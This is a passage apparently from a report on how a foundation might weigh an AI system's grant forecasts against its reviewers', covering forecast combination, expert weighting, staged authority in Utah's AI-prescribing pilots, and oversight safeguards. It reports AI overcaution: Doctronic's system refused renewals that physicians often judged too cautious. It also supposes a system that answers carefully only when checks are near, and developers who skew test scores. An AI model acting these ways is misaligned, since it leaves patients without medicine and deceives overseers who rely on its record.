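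The foundation could easily run into this. Suppose it has five systems with 40 independent judgments each, and the true variances are the 0.04 and 0.001 used above. Even if it knows the first variance exactly, its estimate of the second will be negative about a quarter of the time. With 20 systems this would happen only about 4% of the time, but few funders will have used that many. Wüthrich adds that the weights are no longer optimal when the quantities used to calculate them have to be estimated.

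A rough value of k is usually good enough, which weakens this objection. If the foundation used 20 or 80 when the right value was 40, its estimate for the system with a score of 0.14 would be 0.16 or 0.18 instead of 0.17, and its typical error would be only about 5% larger than the minimum. A sensible guess is therefore better than a formal estimate from three or four systems. The correlation between judgments deserves more attention than k, since raising it from 0 to 0.1 cut Z from 0.5 to 0.17.

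A more serious objection is that an average can hide rare, harmful errors. Paleka and colleagues warn that common measures can fail to reward good forecasting, and that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. The score of 0.14 could come from 40 similar results, or from 39 judgments that average 0.118 and one near-certain forecast that proved wrong and scored 0.98. If that forecast led the foundation to fund a trial that harmed patients, the second record is worse than the first, even though their averages are the same.

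The foundation could weight each judgment by what was at stake. But if one judgment matters as much as the other 39 together, the weighted average is only as reliable as an ordinary average of about four judgments. With k at 40, Z would be about 0.09, so the record would provide very little evidence about the errors that matter most.

A short track record may not yet include some of these errors, just as a short contest may not include a rare disruption. A system that makes a disastrous mistake in 2% of its judgments has a 45% chance of making 40 independent judgments without one. If that happens, we can't distinguish it from a system that never makes such mistakes, whatever value of Z we choose.

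## Combining AI and human judgment

A short track record may not include an AI system's worst mistakes, but a person who knows the field might catch some of them. The foundation's reviewers and staff already form their own views of each application. When they disagree with the AI system, the foundation has to decide how much weight to give each view.

### The weight with the smallest error

Suppose neither source is biased. Let a and h be the typical errors of the AI and the human, and let r be the correlation between those errors. If the AI's estimate gets the weight w and the human's gets the rest, the average squared error of the mixture is:

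w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

This is smallest when:

w(AI) = (h² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

Bates and Granger introduced this method in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022). The table shows the results when a = 1 and h = 1.2, so the human's errors are 20% larger than the AI's.

| Correlation r | Best weight on the AI | Typical error, best weight | Typical error, equal weights |
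|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

At a correlation of 0.5, if the AI gives a project a 60% chance and a reviewer gives it 35%, the best mixture is 52%. Above a correlation of a / h, or 0.83, the formula gives the AI a weight greater than 1 and subtracts part of the reviewer's estimate. Few people would trust an estimated correlation enough to do that, so in practice the reviewer should get no weight, even if they are nearly as accurate as the AI.

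### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The foundation doesn't know a, h or r, and estimating them adds error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work showing that an estimated weight can be further from the best weight than one half is. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that when the best weight is one half, estimating it can only do harm.

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 0.68, so equal weights are off by 0.18. A weight estimated from 10 independent past cases would typically be off by about 0.3. The foundation would need about 24 cases for the estimated weight to do as well as equal weights.

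That figure applies to quantities, such as the number of successes in a cohort. Yes-or-no outcomes need far more cases. Suppose the AI's probabilities are typically 10 percentage points away from a project's true chance of success and the reviewers' are 12 points away. The best weight on the AI is still 0.68, but the luck in whether each project succeeds is much larger than either error. The foundation would need roughly 600 independent projects, or six cohorts, before an estimated weight did as well as equal weights. Because the same luck affects both sources' scores, their errors measured against outcomes would have a correlation of about 0.97, even if their errors in estimating the true chances had a correlation of only 0.5.

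Equal weights do badly when one source is much worse than the other. If the human's typical error were 2 instead of 1.2, averaging would give an error of 1.32, compared with 1 for the AI alone. The foundation could start with equal weights, drop any source that is clearly poor, and move towards estimated weights as results arrive.

### Why independence is hard to get

Combining forecasts works best when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. Wang and colleagues note that this is rare, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. The foundation's reviewers and its AI system read the same application and draw on much of the same published research. A reviewer may also have used an AI system to draft the review.

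*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) measured the effect of giving one source the other's answer. The study used four openly available language models and 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score, after the researchers corrected those forecasts for past miscalibration. Yet adding the four models' forecasts to the existing ones improved the score by 3.35%. So a less accurate source can still help if its errors differ from the other source's.

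The models had made those forecasts without seeing the existing ones. When Tiwari and colleagues showed them the existing forecasts, the models became slightly more accurate, but the maximum gain from mixing the two sets of forecasts fell by 53%. The correlation between the two sets rose from 0.60 to 0.84. This suggests that the models moved towards the forecasts they saw and lost some of the information they could have added.

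The gain is small, and in a separate set of 1,173 later questions it was too uncertain to rule out zero. The models were also fairly weak and had no web search. The method gave them less weight where a market or crowd had more participants. Their weight fell from about 0.20 in the quarter with the lowest participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. A foundation with two reviewers per application is more like a market with few participants, so an AI system may have more to add there.

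### The score for copying

ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the dispute over whether AI has matched superforecasters, shows forecasters a market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasts with those prices, using results up to 11 August 2026. Of 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they were shown. None scored significantly better after a correction for 527 tests.

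Dominus also calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the copying score, and the top AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 5.7 above it.

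Those two leads are significant only without the correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that omitting the correction is fair because other people had singled out both forecasters earlier. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it ranked high on the same benchmark, so luck may explain part of its lead.

Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price may come from copying, from looking up a newer price, or from reaching the same view independently, and outside teams don't publish their prompts. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw, which Good Judgment cites as a sign of copying. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for a better forecast. A forecaster who scores worse than the price may still improve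 on it when the two are combined, as Tiwari and colleagues' models did.

The foundation can calculate its own copying score, because its AI system reads two reviews of each application. Suppose a baseline forecast that gives every project the average success rate scores 0.2475, the reviewers' average probability scores 0.21, and the AI scores 0.20. The AI seems to have improved on the baseline by 0.0475, but copying the reviewers' average would have achieved 0.0375 of that.

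### Recording the human view first

To find out what each source adds, the foundation has to separate them before they influence each other:

1. Each reviewer logs a probability before seeing anything from the AI system.
2. The AI system makes one forecast without the reviews and another with them.
3. Staff then see all the forecasts, log a final probability and give a reason for any change.

It is best to average the reviewers' probabilities with the AI's first forecast. Comparing the AI's second forecast with the reviewers' average shows whether the AI did more than repeat their view. The final probability shows whether discussion helped.

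This procedure stops one source from copying the other but doesn't remove errors they already share. Giving them different evidence might help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that AI forecasters revised their views more substantively when each received different evidence than when all received the same. For example, a reviewer could interview the applicants while the AI system checks their earlier publications.

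### Cooke's classical model

If the foundation uses several reviewers and AI systems, it may want to give more weight to the better ones. Roger Cooke's classical model, which engineers and public health agencies have used for decades, sets the weights using seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or will soon, but the experts don't.

For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers. The true value should fall below the first 5% of the time, below the second 50% of the time and below the third 95% of the time. The numbers create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N seed questions, pₖ for these expected shares and sₖ for the observed ones, the model calculates:

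T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as this expert's by chance. The model multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product sets the expert's weight, but experts whose accuracy score is below a chosen cutoff get zero weight.

Suppose there are 20 seed questions, so the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has an accuracy score of 0.62. A second expert, whose ranges are too narrow, has counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 and a score of 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets 98% of the weight.

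Whether these weights work on new questions has been disputed since at least 2008. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights, and whether it rewards experts for honesty. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time.

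Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that leaving out a question helps the experts who did badly on it, just before the test on that same question. He instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least 20 wins about 0.5% of the time. (Cooke's figure of 0.12% is the chance of at least 21.)

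Later evidence favours Cooke. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), performance weights set on 80% of the seed questions beat equal weights on the remaining 20% in 42 of 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while the average accuracy score fell from 0.54 to 0.43. But these tests only show how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. The answers to the target questions often stay unknown for years, so true out-of-sample tests are rarely possible, as *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges.

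Critics point out that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts may be able to raise their weight by misstating their beliefs. Cooke replied that rules that reward honesty can favour badly calibrated experts. In his example, two forecasters give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. With the other, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. A relative of the Brier score gives the second forecaster the better score. That ranking seems right for the foundation, which mainly needs to tell good projects from bad ones and can correct the probabilities afterwards. Cooke's method is better suited to estimates of quantities, such as how many outside groups will use a project's data.

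The method is also weaker when seed questions share a source of error, because one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert miss many questions at once and get a terrible score. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Even if the questions are independent, there may be too few of them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that 10 seed questions can't establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

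### Short-term questions as seeds for long-term advice

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted AI models with a version of Cooke's approach that uses a logarithmic score. With three similar leading models, weighting made little difference. With seven models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy on a difficult exam from 83.8% for equal weights to 87.8%, about the same as the best single model. All the questions came from exams with known answers, so the test can't show whether the weights would suit three-year forecasts.

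*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) comes closer to what the foundation needs. It recommends tracking forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can yet score forecasts about distant AI developments. It also describes an experiment that shows why the subject of the questions matters. Between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the crowd on Metaculus did, despite their excellent general records.

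The foundation could take its seed questions from its own unfinished projects, such as the 156 forecasts for 2027 described earlier. They cover the right subject, but no one has measured how closely skill on them tracks skill at choosing among new applications, so it would be wrong to use them to set precise weights. They are more useful for finding sources that are clearly overconfident or uninformative, which is also where weighting helped most in Zheng and Zhang's test.

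### Experiments on people working with AI

A person's forecast and an AI's can be averaged, but more often the person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

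The combination of people and AI beat either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One experiment included both cases. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

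Those experiments used older AI systems, and few resemble research funding. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot study with live questions from Polymarket. Ming sorted the people who had AI help into three groups according to how they had used it:

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
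| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The people who checked a prior guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This doesn't count against recording the human view first, because the log keeps that view as a separate forecast and the AI isn't asked to confirm it. The groups are tiny, and Ming formed them afterwards, so the differences may come from the people rather than their methods. The best group also scored slightly worse than the market price. That price is public, so the study can't rule out that some members relied on it.

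Two other studies more closely resemble the foundation's work. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and AI models predicted how new ventures would perform. Averaging the best person's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model alone, and no other pairing of a person with a model showed a benefit. The study did not test people and AI working together.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets in 2023 where researchers and simple trained algorithms bet on whether 30 published findings would replicate. Markets that mixed the two had smaller average errors than the algorithms alone in four of six fields. But the mixed markets were right about 16 findings, while the algorithms were right about 17 by predicting that every finding would replicate. In the three fields that also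 had human-only markets, people alone did much better in psychology, much worse in sociology and about the same in economics. With five findings per field, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### When an override helps

An override is most justified when a person knows something the AI system doesn't. If staff learn on a call that a project's lead scientist is leaving, they have good reason to lower a forecast based only on the application. The forecast horizon may also matter. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large field experiment in retail forecasting, in which automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human adjustments improved accuracy over longer periods in stable conditions. The foundation's forecasts are long-range but also highly uncertain, so that result doesn't show whether human adjustments would improve them.

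The argument against overrides is that people often make them because a forecast differs from what they expected. Sahasrabuddhe (2014), in *Applying Credibility Concepts to Develop Weights for Ultimate Claim Estimators*, observes that actuaries commonly give a method more weight the closer its result is to the number they already had in mind, which removes most of the value of using a second method. He proposes weighting each method according to its past errors, and treating management's own estimate as one more source with a record to check. The back-tests of reserves gave mixed evidence on whether actuaries' adjustments help, so the foundation can't assume that its staff's overrides will.

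An organization can limit the harm from wrongly overriding an AI's forecast by moving only part of the way toward its staff's estimate. Suppose the AI gives a project a 45% chance of success and staff believe the true figure is 25%. Replacing 45% with 25% improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 if staff are right and worsens it by 0.04 if the AI is right, so a full override improves the score on average only if staff are right more than half the time. Moving halfway, to 35%, improves the score by 0.03 if staff are right and worsens it by 0.01 if the AI is right, so staff need to be right only more than a quarter of the time.

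## Setting rules for reliance while the answers are pending

The foundation can move a forecast halfway towards its staff's view, but it either funds a project or doesn't, and some choices bind it for years. So it needs rules for turning an uncertain estimate into a decision. It should write them before the results arrive, while no one knows whose view the results will support.

### A margin for uncertainty

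Claims often cost more than an insurer's best estimate, so insurers hold a margin above it. Shapland and Courchene note that the international accounting standard IFRS 17 and the EU's Solvency II rules both require one.

An insurer can choose its margin by comparing the costs of holding too little and holding too much. Suppose being a million short costs three times as much as holding a million too much. The cheapest reserve then has a 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% chance of being enough. The small triangle used earlier gave a best estimate of 94.5 million. If the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 million, the insurer should add a margin of about 10 million.

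The insurer should record the margin separately from the estimate. If it simply raised its best estimate to be safe, it couldn't tell later whether its method was biased. The foundation should likewise log its AI system's forecasts unchanged and put any caution into the decision rule.

For advice, a margin means requiring a larger expected benefit when the estimate is less certain and the decision is harder to undo. Cohort A had 45 successes, and Benktander's method estimates about 52 for B and 38 for C. The average is 45, compared with 40 before the foundation used AI. Suppose similar funders have seen the same gain, so credibility weighting leaves the advantage at 5 successes a year. Suppose also that this figure is typically off by 8, because the three cohorts can share a lot of error. In the simplest version, the AI's picks are equally likely to produce 13 more successes a year than the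 staff's or 3 fewer.

The foundation is considering whether to disband its review panel and let the AI choose every grant. If it could never rebuild the panel, it would gain 5 successes a year on average. If it keeps the panel, it can return to its old method once it learns that the AI is worse. From then on it can expect ½ × 13 + ½ × 0 = 6.5 extra successes a year. The value of being able to go back is therefore:

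Chance that the AI is worse × average shortfall when it is worse = ½ × 3 = 1.5 successes a year

The foundation should disband the panel only if the money saved could buy more than 1.5 successes a year elsewhere. If the estimate were typically off by 16, the AI would be either 21 successes a year better than the panel or 11 worse. The expected advantage would still be 5, but the panel would be worth keeping unless the money saved could buy more than 5.5 successes a year elsewhere.

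A choice that the foundation can reverse quickly and with little loss needs almost no margin. But few of its choices are fully reversible, because the answers come late. If it follows the AI for three years before learning that the AI is worse, it will have lost 9 successes.

### Staged authority

The foundation can limit such losses by expanding the system's authority in stages. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026 with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

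1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. For about 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescribing, the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot ends after a year. Patients report their progress every week, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so the pilot should detect problems that appear within weeks.

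Harm that appears later is harder to detect. Even if all harm appeared immediately, seeing none in 500 patients would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, because a rate that high would still produce that result 5% of the time. If only a tenth of the eventual harm has appeared when the stage ends, the same result is compatible with an eventual rate of up to 6%. A stage that ends after a set number of patients can therefore end too early to detect delayed harm.

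Liability gives the company a reason to care about harm that appears late. The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

Physicians' reviews provide faster evidence, but they measure agreement, and a physician and an AI system can make the same mistake. Deciding how much agreement to require is also difficult. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy required Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The first test allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass it 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would pass it 13% of the time.

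But physicians also disagree with each other. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If that also holds for psychiatric renewals, a human doctor might fail Legion's test. The foundation should measure how often two of its own reviewers agree before setting a minimum for the AI.

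Agreement with staff can justify a small initial increase in reliance on the AI, but the foundation should base larger increases on final outcomes. Until those arrive, it can cap the number of grants the AI chooses. If the AI chooses 20 of the 100 grants each year, it will have chosen 60 before the final outcomes of the first 20 are known. If all 60 failed, the foundation would lose about 24 successes that its staff's choices would have produced. It can set the yearly cap based on how large a loss it could bear.

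### Triggers for reducing reliance

The foundation also needs to decide in advance what would make it reduce the AI's authority. It could start with these rules:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A cohort has five or fewer successes in its first year | Investigate, and give the AI no new authority until staff can explain the result |
| New successes fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast range two years in a row | Move back one stage |
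| The model, prompt or tools change | Move back one stage until staff have compared the old and new systems on the same applications |
| Someone wants to use the system for a new kind of question | Treat its answers as advice only, and start a separate record |

The first two rules use the actual-versus-expected test, and both are unreliable. A cohort heading for 45 successes should have about 10 in its first year, but would have five or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. If the AI's picks got much worse and the cohort was heading for only 35, a rule that raises an alarm at five or fewer would detect the problem only about 20% of the time.

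The second rule would produce a false alarm in about 8% of ten-year periods if the ranges were accurate and the years independent. But in the back-test of home insurance, 30% of results fell below the estimated 10th percentile. With ranges that poor, about half of ten-year periods would include a false alarm. These two triggers should therefore lead to a temporary reduction and an investigation, without anyone presuming that the system has failed.

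The other two triggers don't depend on late results, so the foundation can apply them immediately. A new version needs a check because only part of the old version's record carries over. Nolla's contract restricts new uses. The company can't use its exemption for services outside its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any change. That limit may soon matter, because the company is exploring birth control prescriptions and hopes to treat patients as young as 13.

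A dispute over Doctronic shows why it helps to agree on triggers early. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, urged the state to suspend it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) quotes the office's finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". At about the same time, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said it was too early for firm conclusions about overall performance. Both statements could be true, because physicians were still approving every renewal. But the board and the office had not agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify a suspension.

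### When someone gains from a wrong estimate

All these rules assume that the people who report the estimates are trying to get them right. Insurers often have reasons to underestimate claims, because low reserves make their finances look healthier.

US regulators check insurers with a set of financial ratios and usually intervene when four or more are outside their limits. Gaver and Paterson (2004), in *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?*, found that almost two-thirds of the insurers that would have broken four or more limits adjusted their reserves enough to report fewer than four.

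Petroni (1992) found in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* that financially weak insurers also tend to set lower reserves than others. Grace and Leverty (2012) confirmed the pattern in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* but doubted that these insurers were trying to escape regulators' attention. Honest mistakes could also produce part of the pattern, since an insurer that underestimates its claims may charge too little and become weak. Grace and Leverty found that insurers raise their reserves to reduce taxes and to soften the effect of price limits, so a motive can distort an estimate in either direction.

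Insurers may also smooth their earnings by reserving too much in good years and too little in bad ones. This is difficult to test because the reserve changes the reported profit. *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014) avoids this problem by looking at investment income, and finds that reserve errors between 1991 and 2012 grew with investment risk. That fits smoothing, but insurers that take more investment risk may also estimate claims less carefully.

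### Actuarial safeguards and their AI counterparts

Since 1990, nearly all US insurers have needed a qualified actuary's signed opinion on their reserves. Before that, many states required no opinion, and others accepted one from a company officer who claimed to be competent. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Study of Insurance Company Insolvencies from 1969-87* (1990) asked state regulators about failed insurers. The regulators named a cause for 79 failures and cited under-reserving in 46. Most of the failed insurers had no opinion on their reserves. Regulators described the opinion in nine cases, and five of those opinions contained no reservations. The sample is too small to show whether opinions work, and it leaves out any insurers that an actuary's warning saved.

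The reviewer's independence seems to matter. Gaver and Paterson (2001) studied the 1993 reserves of 465 insurers and found that under-reserving by weak insurers almost disappeared when the auditor and the actuary both came from the six largest accounting firms. In *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion*, Kamiya and Milidonis (2018) found that, among appointed actuaries employed by their insurers, those who were also company officers set reserves differently from those who were not, in ways linked to taxes and earnings.

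Researchers disagree about how well outside checks on insurers' reserves work. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) reports that regulators' examinations reduce under-reserving, while *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics* describes auditors and regulators as generally ineffective at preventing manipulation. Insurers with something to hide may avoid strict reviewers, which would make those reviewers look more effective than they are.

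Some of these safeguards have partial counterparts for AI systems in 2026:

| Safeguard | In insurance | For AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed actuary | A named, qualified person signs an opinion on the reserves | Apparently none for long-range advice |
| External review | Auditors, outside actuaries and regulators examine the insurer | Partial: METR has examined Anthropic, and Utah has arranged outside checks of Doctronic's data |
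| Published development | US insurers' annual statements show how their past estimates have changed | Partial: public contests publish scores, mostly for short-range forecasts |
| Professional standards | Actuaries must follow their profession's standards, for example by avoiding contradictory assumptions | Apparently none for people who vouch for an AI system's forecasts |

The foundation can create its own version of the third safeguard by publishing its log each year, including every revision. It could also appoint someone to sign a yearly opinion on the AI system's record, but there would be no established profession to set standards for that person or support them in a dispute with management.

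### When a developer grades its own system

Developers still produce much of the evidence about their own systems. A Claude model assigned the levels of automation behind Anthropic's 26% figure, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied its first results. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations.

A developer usually gains from a high score because it helps sell the system, but one facing restrictions on powerful AI might prefer a low score on some tests. A developer can also run several tests and publish only the best result. Even if the developer has no motive to skew the score, a grader built on the same model as the system it grades may share that system's errors.

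The foundation's staff have interests too, since the manager who bought the system may want it to succeed and a reviewer whose job is at risk may want it to fail. Someone outside both groups should keep the log and apply the resolution rules, for a fee that doesn't depend on the score. That person should also score some long-range answers that nobody had planned to check, in case the system produces careful answers only when people will check them soon.

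### The cost of too little trust

This caution could make the foundation ignore good advice for years. If the AI's picks would produce 5 more successes a year, waiting three years for proof means 15 fewer successes. The log would include every AI-chosen project that failed but not the 15 missed successes. Staff who expect blame only for visible failures will therefore tend to ask for too much proof.

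The objection is strong when a choice is reversible. In the earlier example, using the AI for three years would either gain 39 successes or lose 9, with equal probability. A foundation that can tolerate losing 9 successes should start using the AI now, unless the AI might also cause a rare disaster that these averages don't include.

Doctronic's early results suggest that too much caution can be the more common error. The AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and physicians judged 31% of the refusals they reviewed to be too cautious. If that share applies to all refusals, the AI wrongly turned down about 9% of requests. For 3% of its approvals, or about 2% of requests, neither of two physicians supported the decision. One wrong approval may do more harm than several wrong refusals, but wrong refusals may leave patients without medicine they need.

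The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed how much of a patient's medical record the AI should see. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends strongly encouraging patients to share their records or have an additional telehealth appointment, while still serving those who decline. The office counted the harm from missed medication as one reason for not requiring either.

The foundation can see some of what it loses by restricting its use of the AI if it gives every restriction an expiry date, so that staff have to justify renewing it. It can also fund a random sample of the projects that the AI recommended and staff rejected. Funding five a year would give it 20 projects after four years, and their success rate would typically be within about 11 percentage points of the true rate for all such projects. That is too imprecise to show whether the AI or the staff choose better,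 but if 14 of the 20 succeeded, the foundation would know that its staff had been rejecting good advice.
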